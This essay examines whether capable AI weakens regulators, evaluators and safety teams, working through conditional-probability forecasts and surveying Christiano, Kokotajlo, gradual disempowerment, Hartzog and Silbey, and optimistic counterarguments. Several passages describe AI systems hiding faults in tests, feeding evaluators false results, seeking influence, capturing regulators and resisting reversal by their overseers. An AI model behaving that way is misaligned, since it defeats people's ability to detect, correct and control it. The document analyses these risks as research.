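# How Advanced AI Could Weaken the Institutions That Oversee It

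## What it means for AI capabilities to weaken oversight

AI oversight means checking how companies and governments build artificial intelligence, and stopping them when something is wrong. The claim that AI weakens its own oversight is that, as the technology advances, the same abilities that make an AI system hard to control also make it harder for overseers to notice problems or act on them. If that is true, estimates of the danger from AI that treat the technical and institutional problems separately are probably too low.

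Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release a new model, and she has to rely on the company's safety report. The company's staff were short of time and the model was good at the work, so they used it to write many of the tests, sort through the results and draft the report. She receives a fluent document of several hundred pages, without the raw results. If she asks an AI assistant to summarize it, that assistant may well be an earlier model from the same company. If the new model has a fault that its own tests miss, the fluent writing makes the fault harder for her to notice, and nobody at the company read the results by hand because the model was so useful. But the model may also have found a dozen faults that tired engineers would have missed. Whether she is worse off than she would be with a report produced by people alone is an empirical question.

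An *oversight institution* is any body whose job includes checking AI development, including a developer's own safety and governance staff, outside evaluators, regulators, legislatures, courts and the press. *Institutional competence* is how reliably such a body notices a problem, judges it correctly, decides in time and makes the decision hold. For example, a regulator reviewing a company's report on a new AI model has to notice that the report leaves out a kind of test, and then judge whether the omission matters. She has to decide before the release date, because a correct decision six months later may have no effect, and the company has to obey her. AI can strengthen one of these abilities while weakening another. Software that flags odd passages may help her notice more than her predecessors did, while the company grows rich enough from the same technology to outlast her in court.

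*Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Developers shape a system largely by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them, but a system can earn the reward without learning what they wanted. Many researchers expect alignment to get harder as systems become more capable, because it is harder for people to check work they could not do themselves.

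### Multiplying two failures

A *catastrophe estimate* is a probability that AI causes a disaster on the largest scale. Forecasters usually calculate it by dividing the events leading to disaster into steps, giving each step a probability, and multiplying. Joseph Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking AI are one such set of steps, and the four-layer model of Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne is another. For example, a forecaster who gives 20% to developers building a seriously misaligned system, and 40% to oversight institutions failing to notice or correct it, gets an estimate of 8%.

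Her sum depends on an *independence assumption*: that the chance of institutional failure is the same whether or not the system is misaligned. Where the assumption fails, the second number has to be a *conditional probability*, the chance that institutions fail given that the system is misaligned. The general rule, with the upright bar standing for "given", is

P(misaligned and uncorrected) = P(misaligned) × P(institutions fail | misaligned).

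If the conditional probability is 50% rather than 40%, the answer is 10%. A forecaster who estimated the conditional probability well from the start has nothing to correct.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview from 80,000 Hours, host Robert Wiblin illustrates conditional probability with a die. The chance that a hidden roll is a 2 is one in six, but it rises to one in three once the listener learns that the number is even. Ord, a philosopher, doubts most stories in which separate disasters combine, unless the disasters are correlated, because two independent disasters with a chance of one in a hundred each will coincide only one time in 10,000.

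The hint about the die changes the probability without affecting the die. So a forecaster may have good reason to raise her conditional probability even if AI has no effect on institutions.

### Why the two failures might go together

One possibility is that the release of a misaligned model and weak regulation have a *common cause*. Companies in a commercial race test their models less thoroughly, which makes a misaligned release more likely. The same race gives governments a reason to regulate their own companies less strictly. Neither failure causes the other. Regulation would be just as weak if the models were less capable but the race were equally intense.

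Shared evidence can also connect the two numbers in the forecaster's beliefs, even if they aren't connected in the world. Suppose she bases both on the companies' published accounts of their own safety work. If those accounts are too rosy, both numbers are too low, and a single scandal will lead her to raise both. She will have learned something about the regulator, even though the scandal didn't make the regulator any worse.

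Definitions of the steps can also overlap. A forecaster may count a misaligned system as an "alignment failure" only if its developer has released it. That definition includes the failure of the developer's safety staff, which is part of the institutional step, in the technical step. Better definitions remove the overlap and require no new knowledge of AI or regulators.

The claim that AI capabilities weaken oversight is a claim about direct causation. The *direct link* is the effect that more capable AI would have on institutions' competence if the race, the evidence and the definitions stayed the same. This effect may be negative, zero or positive, and its sign may differ between a newspaper and a safety team. Strictly speaking, a negative link would also make capability a common cause, because it would contribute to both failures, but the term "common cause" is more useful for factors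 outside the technology, such as the race.

The 50% in the example can arise in just this way. Say the forecaster thinks it equally likely that the next generation of AI will be moderately capable or highly capable, and gives these (invented) figures:

| | Misaligned system | Institutions fail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate capability | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| High capability | 30% | 60% | 18% |
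| Average | 20% | 40% | 10% |

Within each row the failures are independent, so the last column is the product of their probabilities. The averages are the 20% and 40% she started with, and multiplying them gives 8%. The true joint probability is 10%, because both failures are more likely when capability is high. Someone who is sure that capability will be high, but still judges regulators by their record with weaker systems, makes a larger error. That person multiplies 30% by 20% and gets 6%, when the right answer is 18%.

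Nothing in the table requires an AI system to act against its overseers. Capable AI would weaken oversight even if every system did what its developers intended, because people would still come to rely on a useful tool, and a company with a profitable one would still have money to spend on lobbying. The imaginary regulator's trouble came from a fluent report and unread test results, and it would have been the same if the model's fault had been an ordinary defect with no aim behind it. A misaligned system might also act against its overseers, by hiding its faults during tests or giving its evaluators false results, and this would make oversight harder. But that can occur only where alignment has already failed, so a forecaster will naturally count it among the dangers of misalignment rather than as an effect of capable AI as such.

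### Absolute and relative decline

An institution can become worse at its job in two senses. In an *absolute decline*, it becomes worse at a task it used to do. For example, inspectors who once read test results themselves but now leave this to software may lose the ability after some years. In a *relative decline*, the inspectors are as good as before, but AI has made the task harder because the results are longer or concern work in chemistry or programming that no inspector can follow.

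An institution's decline can be absolute or relative, and testing it on its old work would show which. If inspectors do worse on cases from ten years ago than their predecessors did, the decline is absolute. If they do equally well on those cases and fail only on new ones, it is relative.

An inspector outclassed by an AI system lets through the same faults as an incompetent one, so the distinction hardly matters for public safety. It matters a good deal for the claim that AI capabilities cause oversight to weaken. A large part of what makes alignment difficult is that people cannot easily tell whether a highly capable system is doing what they intended. Inspectors may well face this difficulty too, and it may justify a high probability of institutional failure, but it is the same difficulty rather than a separate finding about institutions. A forecaster who sets that probability high because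 capable systems are hard to check, then raises it again because "AI weakens its overseers", has counted one difficulty twice.

The restatement is close but incomplete. It fits noticing and judging much better than deciding and enforcing. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law falls behind when developers release new models every few months, even if everyone can easily see what each model is doing. This is also relative decline, but it comes from the pace of development, and solving the alignment problem would not by itself make the legislature faster.

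Absolute decline is the more distinctive claim. It is also harder to prove, because its defenders have to show that people or organisations have lost an ability and that AI caused the loss.

### AI as a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord distinguishes an existential risk, which threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, from an *existential risk factor*, which does its damage indirectly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) paraphrases his definition of a risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but can make an existential catastrophe more likely, or reduce humanity's ability to respond to one. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Existential risk factor*, which cites the same book, includes only the increase in probability. The two definitions are nearly equivalent, since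 a society less able to respond is more likely to end in catastrophe, but the longer one explicitly includes the reduced ability to respond, which is the part that concerns oversight.

Ord measures a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall without it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he guesses that ruling out war between great powers would cut existential risk over the coming century by about a tenth. Since he puts the total at one in six, great-power war accounts for about one chance in sixty. That is much more than he assigns to asteroids, which, unlike a war, could destroy humanity directly. The contributions of different factors do not have to add up to the total because they overlap, so once one factor is removed, removing another eliminates less risk.

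The imaginary button would remove AI systems' effect on the competence of the people who check them, while leaving the systems exactly as capable as they are. That effect is a risk factor if pressing the button would lower total risk, and what Ord calls a *security factor* if pressing it would raise total risk, because AI had been helping. The race among developers would go on as before, so the test excludes the race's own effect on risk.

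How much a factor matters depends on the size of the risk it affects. Ord thinks that the strain of climate change on governments could be significant mainly because it might raise the largest risks, such as AI or engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. Weak oversight of AI would directly affect one of these risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite his estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century, so a factor responsible for a tenth of that risk would account for one percentage point. Ord offers his figures, which date from 2020, as rough guesses. He also calls the concept of such factors dangerous, because almost anything worth having, such as better education, can pass for a security factor, and people may drift from neglected, specific work into generic good causes. The phrase "weak institutions" calls for the same caution, because it can fit nearly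 any disaster after the fact unless somebody names the mechanism.

Much writing on existential risk from AI assumes systems with at least human-level general intelligence. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen dropped that assumption and looked for mechanisms by which systems already in use, or close to it, could contribute to the risk. They draw on a distinction by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe between misuse, which is deliberate harm by a user; accidents, which are unexpected behaviour by a system; and *structural risks*, which come from the way a system changes its environment. The effect of capable AI on its overseers, apart from any deliberate action by a misaligned system, is a structural risk in this sense.

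The paper's main result is a causal diagram. Current and near-term AI is on the left, with arrows leading to cybersecurity, to social media and recommender systems, and to power relations between states, between states and corporations, and between states and citizens. The existential risks on the right include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, unaligned artificial general intelligence and a stable repressive regime. Two general risk factors, *diverted resources* and *compromised political decision-making*, are between the two sides.

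Political decision-making can be compromised in two ways. First, recommender systems and the brevity of social media leave the public more polarised and less informed, so elected representatives become unwilling to compromise and laws on pressing problems become harder to pass. Second, companies lobby governments and dispute regulation. When the Australian government proposed in February 2021 to make platforms pay for the news they distribute, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country before the sides reached an agreement. This example concerns enforcement more than understanding, and the companies' leverage came at least as much from their size as from anything their AI systems could do.

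The diagram also contains a common cause. Arrows for an AI arms race run from relations between states to both unaligned general intelligence, because competitors cut corners on safety, and diverted resources, because governments attend to the race and neglect other dangers. This resembles the commercial race described earlier, except that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat the arms race as itself partly a result of AI. Such an effect reaches institutions through rivalry between states, and it would weaken them even if no official ever read a persuasive report or relied on an AI assistant.

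The diagram is weak evidence for the direct link. The paper presents it as a hypothesis with plausible pathways, puts no numbers on the arrows, and calls any comparison of their sizes speculative. The systems it considered in 2022 were mostly recommender algorithms, surveillance tools and synthetic media, not models that draft safety reports. The diagram's political box includes electorates and legislatures, but the diagram leaves out a developer's safety staff and outside evaluators.

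The diagram is also deliberately one-sided. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge in their introduction that AI could do much to help people devise and coordinate responses to existential risks, but say they do not aim to weigh the good effects against the bad. An AI tool that helped an evaluator find faults, or a legislator understand a bill, would strengthen the same institutions. Because the diagram omits such effects, it cannot show whether AI leaves oversight weaker or stronger on balance.

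## The case that capable AI weakens its overseers

AI developers want systems that understand what customers mean, write well and finish long projects without help, but they can't easily confine these abilities to the work they have in mind. This is the starting point of the *shared-capability argument*, according to which several of the abilities that make an AI system hard to align also make AI development harder to supervise and institutions less competent.

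| Capability | How it makes alignment harder | How it could weaken an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling people | A system can learn to please the people who grade it instead of doing what they wanted | Companies can fit their arguments to each official or legislator |
| Producing plausible text in volume | Graders can't read everything, and they miss fluent errors | Reports, letters and legal filings arrive faster than staff can check them |
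| Carrying out long tasks alone | People see the result but few of the steps | Staff stop doing the work that taught them to judge it |
| Recognising tests | A system can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere | Evaluators certify behaviour that doesn't last |

In training, a system that predicts its human graders well can raise its marks by doing better work or by making its work look better. According to *Success without dignity*, an EA Forum post on how the world might avoid an AI catastrophe, the danger depends partly on how much a system can gain by deceiving, manipulating or overpowering its supervisors. Outside training, the system could use the same skill while doing only what it was asked, for example if a lobbyist told it to find the argument most likely to reassure a particular legislator.

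Volume matters because an agency's staff have a fixed number of hours. Suppose an agency normally receives 400 letters about a proposed rule and now receives 40,000, all different and all well argued. Its staff can skim them or have an AI system sort them, but either way they will know less about each letter than they used to.

When an AI system carries out a long task, fewer people are watching. If five engineers spend two weeks testing a model, each of them has a chance to notice something odd, argue about it or tell a journalist. Giving the job to an AI system and having one engineer read the result saves the company most of the labour, but it also removes most of these chances for someone to notice a problem and raise it.

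A system that recognises tests may fool its evaluators, but that failure is a danger of misalignment. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) warns that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Tailored arguments, mass-produced text and delegated work are better evidence that capability itself weakens overseers, because they can burden an institution even when every system does what its user wants.

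The argument doesn't show how much capable AI would affect oversight, or even whether it would weaken or strengthen it, because evaluators can use capable AI too. Defenders of the argument need some reason to think that AI's abilities will help the people being evaluated more than the evaluators.

### Persuasion and goals that are easy to measure

Christiano argues that trial and error works well on goals that can be measured quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. This method can't help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because that takes an understanding of why a policy would have good results. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to make someone feel certain than to make her better informed. People already favour the measurable goal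 in each case, and machine learning widens the gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies.

Even when training a single model, developers can check whether an answer is persuasive faster than whether it is correct. An ordinary grader can say within a minute whether an answer convinced her, but checking its correctness may take an expert an afternoon. A system could therefore become persuasive before it becomes reliable, even if nobody intended to make it persuasive.

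A regulator's success is harder to measure than a company's sales or the votes a lobbyist wins, because she succeeds when a disaster doesn't happen and may never know which of her decisions prevented it. If AI mostly helps people reach goals they can measure, it will help companies more than regulators.

In Christiano's story, the gap keeps growing. Companies pursuing profit end up making much of it by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police forces drive down complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Laws seem to address real problems while making those problems harder for the public to see. For a while, people notice and choose better measures. Later, choosing them becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand the job to another trial-and-error process, which has its own measurable target.

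Everyone may never agree at any one time that things have gone wrong. People really are getting richer, and serious critics can argue that the machines' goals are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

The second half of the post concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training could produce them by accident, because scoring well would help such a system gain influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. He compares efforts to suppress these systems to an immune system, and says they work only while the people responsible understand more than the systems they are trying to catch. Once machines reason better than people, the suppression has to be automated too, and the systems that do it may themselves seek influence.

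Society might not respond to the risks of AI until a medium-sized failure gives it a clear warning, and that failure may never come if engineers are good at fixing small ones. In the least dramatic scenario for losing control, military leaders issue an order and nobody carries it out.

Christiano returned to the difficulty of reversing course in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating their work to AI equivalent to 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the system they had built would be powerful enough to stop them from undoing the change. Counting the AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world would want the arrangement to continue. An overseer in that world might notice the problem and judge it correctly but still be unable to enforce a decision.

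This supports the direct link less than it seems to. Christiano presents these as the most important problems *if* researchers fail to solve intent alignment, which roughly means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Most of the institutional decline in his story therefore results from that technical failure. The story gives a forecaster good reason to set a high probability that institutions fail given a misaligned system, but much less reason to think that capable, well-behaved AI would damage them. The exception is the early stage, when people use obedient tools to pursue crude targets, and Christiano says this stage would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

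In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), a Center on Long-Term Risk post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects people to use AI to persuade one another. He thinks this could damage a society's *collective epistemology*, or its ability to work out together what is true, even if no AI system is misaligned. Such a society would be worse at noticing and solving problems in general, including AI safety problems. This would be an absolute decline, and could affect legislators, journalists and safety staff at the same time. Kokotajlo thinks it would be almost as bad if only the people working on AI risk, or the people they were trying to influence, became worse at reasoning.

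Most of the persuasion tools Kokotajlo describes already existed in some form in 2020. Campaigns analysed audiences, recommendation algorithms chose what people read, and chatbots talked to them. A "coach" would study a target's past conversations and advise a human persuader on what to say next. He also imagines drugs that make people suggestible, and inputs that work on AI systems as a perfect argument might work on a person. Complicated persuasion strategies may need more practice than any human can get, but an AI system could learn from millions of conversations with similar people. People once had time to learn to see through a new kind of propaganda, but a system that learns constantly may adapt faster than they do. Kokotajlo thinks even a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

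He expects the main users to be ideologies, in a broad sense, which would get better at keeping their members and recruiting new ones. More people would then try to suppress inconvenient science or refuse to compromise, at a time when AI is creating new problems that people can only solve together. He thinks it possible but unlikely that true claims will instead prevail more often if every side of a debate has excellent software for making arguments, because two decades of widespread internet use don't seem to have had that effect. This evidence is thin, since it rests on his impression of a period in which many other things changed.

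Kokotajlo labels the post speculation and doesn't expect AI propaganda to drive the world insane. He thinks progress will probably be slow, defences will improve too, and things will get worse, but not massively. He gives a 5% chance that the problem is more important than alignment. He thinks even a small deterioration would leave less time, because the deadline that matters is when people can no longer reduce the risk, which may come well before any AI system takes control.

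An official who has used the same AI assistant every day for a year, and found it right whenever she could check, has some reason to believe it when she can't. A short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot may have little effect, since people have long experience of strangers who want something from them. Experiments on persuasion can measure how large these effects are.

### When institutions no longer need people

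Overseers might also stop serving the public without anyone having changed their minds. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI improves only step by step and no AI system ever tries to seize power. They make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
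2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts, such as voting, and also because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
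6. If they all drift far enough, people may be unable to command resources or influence events, or even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the distinction between two kinds of human influence. *Explicit control* includes elections, strikes and boycotts. *Implicit alignment* arises because economies, cultures and states have always needed people to function. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well any system, human or artificial, satisfies what people want. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

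A shop sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because they are paid to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did that work instead, most people would lose much of their influence over what the economy produces, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

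An agency could run short of trained inspectors before any software is good enough to replace them. People won't spend years learning a skill that they expect a machine to take over, and employers won't pay to teach it.

Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful an ideology could become. If AI systems could invent and spread ideas by themselves, that limit would be weaker, and harmful new ideas might arrive faster than people could learn to resist them.

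States are the most relevant case for oversight. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that governments became more responsive to their citizens partly because they needed educated workers, willing soldiers and people who would pay taxes without constant coercion. In return, governments provided schools and political rights. *Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position.

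A government also depends on its people to serve as police and soldiers. If it badly mistreats the population it recruits from, the army may stage a coup or stand aside during an uprising, and individual soldiers can refuse to obey. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken these checks, and might let a government stop a protest before it began.

Law depends on people because officials and judges use discretion when they apply it. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, much of that discretion would disappear, and the law might become too complicated for citizens to use without an AI system of their own. Governments would still have good reasons to adopt such systems, which would be cheaper and faster than human officials and would not take bribes or build up power of their own. A country that refused them might also fall behind its rivals.

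Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, *relative disempowerment*, people may live well while losing influence. Crime and petty corruption might well fall. Elections continue and oversight boards still meet, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A board that wants to review a decision may need more AI to understand it. In the more severe outcome, *absolute disempowerment*, people lose basic freedoms or can't meet basic needs.

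These terms measure the power of citizens, not the competence of institutions. An automated agency might notice more faults and decide faster than its human predecessor, yet have no strong reason to act for the public. A forecaster who looked only at the agency's skill would miss this danger.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may fail to keep one another in check because influence runs both ways. A government can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain a government, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and attitudes.

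Fixing one system can also shift the problem to another. If AI takes most jobs and the state shares out the profits, citizens are better off, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, which gives it more power over them. If the state instead tries to protect citizens from harmful AI-made culture, it ends up deciding what they may see and hear. Giving voters more power over the state helps only as long as the culture that shapes their opinions is sound. Meanwhile, the incentives to replace people with AI affect the economy, culture and the state at the same time.

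The argument depends on how much of a state's good behaviour comes from its need for citizens. Rentier states are some evidence that the need matters. But most pensioners do no paid work and elected governments keep paying them, which suggests that votes and settled law can protect people who contribute little to the economy. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and the state still needs those workers, so the example doesn't show what would happen if the state needed almost nobody.

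The argument also depends on AI doing a large share of the work, because until then a government can't get most of its revenue from AI. It is much less relevant to whether a safety team will catch a fault in next year's model. The paper suggests measures of lost influence, such as the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in making policy, but gives no evidence from them that the loss has begun.

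### Harm from AI that works as designed

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, think AI has already begun to weaken institutions. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, which the *UC Law Journal* published in 2026, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". These systems include language models, facial recognition and automated content moderation.

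They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a whole field, such as medicine or law. An *organisation*, such as a hospital or a court, puts those norms into practice. People accept a court's judgment partly because they believe its judges follow certain rules and give honest reasons. An oversight institution is an organisation in this sense, and it also depends on such norms, because an evaluator's report is of little use unless readers trust how evaluators work.

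Hartzog and Silbey focus on *affordances*, the uses that a tool's design makes easy. They argue that AI systems make three harmful things easy.

People hand AI tasks that require skill and judgment, partly because its output looks more accurate than it is. Their skills then decline, and they spend their time repairing the AI's mistakes. Institutions normally pass expertise from experienced members to newer ones, but this breaks down if the newer ones never do the work.

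AI also makes it easy to skip steps in a decision. A slow procedure with several levels of authority gives people chances to stop, disagree and change course. Automation removes some of these chances, and it may leave moral choices to a machine when a person ought to make them. The organisation becomes faster but less able to adapt. In a safety team, the skipped step might be the meeting where a junior engineer would have said that a test result looked wrong.

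The last charge is that AI isolates people. Someone who can ask a machine has less need to ask a colleague, and colleagues who seldom talk don't build the trust they need to argue in good faith. This matters for oversight because a person who has doubts about a release usually needs allies to stop it.

Hartzog and Silbey say that AI does this damage when people use it as designed, and they reject the common reply that it is a neutral tool which bad people can misuse. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, a podcast interview with the two, Hendrix (2026) likewise describes them as believing that AI mostly works as intended and erodes institutions in the process. If they are right, the direct link is already negative and doesn't depend on misaligned AI. Their final warning of social dissolution, however, applies only if no rules limit the spread of AI.

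The most damaging criticism of Hartzog and Silbey's argument comes from Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, in a response whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions are already fragile, but Perlman thinks they measure AI against ideal universities, courts and newspapers. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between flawed AI help and no help.

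Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both pieces for the law journal Jotwell in April 2026, finds this objection skilful but somewhat beside the point. He values the article for treating institutions as social processes held together by norms, rather than as machines that produce educated students or healthy patients. He suggests that Perlman weighs harms against benefits in the ordinary way, while Hartzog and Silbey are closer to a precautionary principle, under which a catastrophic and irreversible threat justifies action before the evidence is complete.

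That may be a good defence of a policy, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who needs to know how likely the harm is. The direct link compares institutions with more capable AI to the same institutions without it. Perlman is right on this point, because a comparison with an ideal court can't show how likely that harm is, however badly AI compares with the ideal.

Horwitz objects instead that the decline is older than the technology. In 2020, reporters at *The New York Times* publicly criticised the paper's opinion editor, although he ran a separate department, and the publisher gave way to them. Horwitz takes this as a sign that people had stopped respecting roles and hierarchy before AI could have caused this. He suspects that AI is speeding up a decline that had already begun. His view still allows for a negative direct link, but a smaller one than the article's title suggests.

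The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admired the paper but wanted the word "generative" in its title, because he reads it as a critique of current approaches, not of every possible kind of AI. He is right that the critique is limited, since Hartzog and Silbey write of AI's "current design", but his title would be too narrow because their definition also covers facial recognition and other predictive systems.

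Silbey and Hartzog discussed their article with Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, on the Lawfare podcast *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026). They talked about whether skill loss from AI differs from what earlier technologies caused, and how AI can undermine expertise by being accurate as well as by being inaccurate. A tool that is nearly always right gives people little reason to keep practising. They also discussed why the article pairs such a sweeping diagnosis with such modest remedies. Horwitz made a similar point the following month, calling the remedies generic.

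There is also a case for building AI tools for specific institutions instead of relying on general-purpose ones. For instance, an evaluator's tool could require her to record her own judgment before showing her the AI's. If such tools avoid most of the damage, then the problem is how companies design and sell AI today, and more capable AI need not make institutions worse.

### How capable, and how misaligned?

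These writers differ on how capable AI must be before it weakens its overseers. Hartzog and Silbey argue that the systems already in use are capable enough. Kokotajlo assumes persuasion tools somewhat better than those of 2020, but nothing close to general intelligence. Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that can replace people in most kinds of work. Christiano assumes AI that reasons better than people do, and only his scenario depends on a failure to align it.

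Evidence from today's institutions therefore tests some of these claims much better than others. If officials who used AI for a year became worse at their jobs, that would strongly support Hartzog and Silbey but barely affect the case for Christiano's forecast. If the officials became better, that would count heavily against Hartzog and Silbey but only slightly against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect a society on its way to disempowerment to look prosperous and well run. That makes their claim hard to refute in advance, which is also a reason for forecasters not to treat it as established.

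They disagree just as much about what would help. Solving the alignment problem would prevent most of what Christiano describes. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and Hartzog and Silbey would say that a system that works as its designers intended is already harmful. A forecaster who multiplies the chance of a misaligned system by the chance that institutions fail to correct it can account for Christiano's scenario in the second probability. But the catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without a misaligned system, so she would have to estimate its probability separately and add it to the total.

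## The case that AI strengthens institutions, and the case that their weakness has other causes

Some writers would reject much of this because they expect AI to make institutions more competent on balance. Others think institutions fail for reasons that predate capable AI, such as commercial competition, slow procedures and political attacks on agencies, and would fail about as often without it.

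### How AI could make overseers more competent

Overseers usually have too few skilled analysts, and the companies they oversee can afford more. Suppose a regulator has two analysts on a case and the company has two hundred. If each side gets AI systems that do the work of fifty analysts, the company's advantage falls from a hundred to one to about five to one. The company may run more copies, since it has more money and may own the machines. But an extra hour of analysis helps most when a side has few to begin with, which is some reason to expect the weaker side to gain more.

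MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could help people check facts, forecast events and reason better. They want people to start building and testing such tools now, along with tools for making deals and advising decision-makers, so that the tools are widely used before AI dramatically speeds up research. They also want governments to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI.

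They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and they illustrate the difficulty by imagining the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led the Americans to take a much riskier course.

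Good advice would help in such a decade, but people would still think and argue at their usual speed, and committees would still meet on fixed dates. During the pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. So MacAskill and Moorhouse only partly support the optimists. They think AI could help officials notice and judge problems better, while the pace of change leaves officials too little time to decide. They also say that AI could distort a society's shared reasoning as well as improve it, and they don't expect the good outcome to happen by itself.

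Forecasting is one of these skills that people can score. In 2026 an AI system won a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament for predicting current events on the forecasting site Metaculus. This partly answers Christiano's worry that trial and error favours crude goals, because developers can easily measure a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known, and can train a system on it directly. A regulator might ask such a system how likely a company is to miss a safety deadline. But tournament questions have clear answers within months, and a regulator most needs to know whether a model has a hidden fault, which may never become clear. The system's win was also probably due in part to luck, since it was a single tournament.

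AI systems can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with those in the treatment group for three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found none of them false. Boissin and colleagues (2025) later found that the conversations worked about equally well when participants were told they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that people were responding to the evidence rather than to the authority of a machine.

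The experimenters chose which side the model argued for, and a lobbyist could choose the other. Still, the result is better evidence than Kokotajlo's impression that true claims gain no advantage when everyone has good software for making arguments.

Evaluators may have an advantage over AI systems that try to deceive them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. They point out that progress in AI improves the detection of deception as well as deception itself, and that defenders can look inside the system they are examining. How much that access helps depends on how well researchers can interpret what they find.

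### Making government easier to check

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, by the law professor Nicholas Caputo (2026), makes a detailed proposal for using AI to oversee government agencies. It describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which an agency needs experts to deal with a complicated technology, but their expertise makes its decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Caputo traces the trap to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted to this difficulty when the Supreme Court was deliberating over a technical emissions case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

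Courts couldn't redo the science, so they responded by checking whether the agency had kept a record, given its reasons and disclosed its evidence. These procedural requirements accumulated until they became a burden. The US government recently took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. Officials had to process 700,000 comments, and they wrote a 200-page preamble, although the law asks for a "concise general statement".

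Caputo thinks AI could loosen the trap by making complicated decisions cheaper to understand. A judge could ask which assumptions an agency's conclusion rests on, and a legislator could question a record of many thousands of pages. He proposes three legal changes to govern the agencies' own use of AI:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use, with its purpose, test results and versions.
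- If updating a system amounted to amending a rule, the agency would have to go through the process for amending a rule.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI systems to a set standard, instead of deferring to their expertise.

One audit could cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

A judge who uses AI to read a record that an agency wrote with AI is in much the same position as the regulator with her fluent safety report. Caputo accepts that a court that asks whether an agency audited its tools is again checking procedure. He would like courts to be able to check the reasoning itself, but he calls this more speculative, because it depends on progress in alignment and in understanding what happens inside AI systems.

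The forecaster has the least reason to trust an AI auditor in a world with misaligned systems. AI could therefore make institutions much better on average and still help them very little in the case that matters for her estimate. This worry is smaller if the auditor is a simpler model or comes from a different developer, because it may not share the misalignment.

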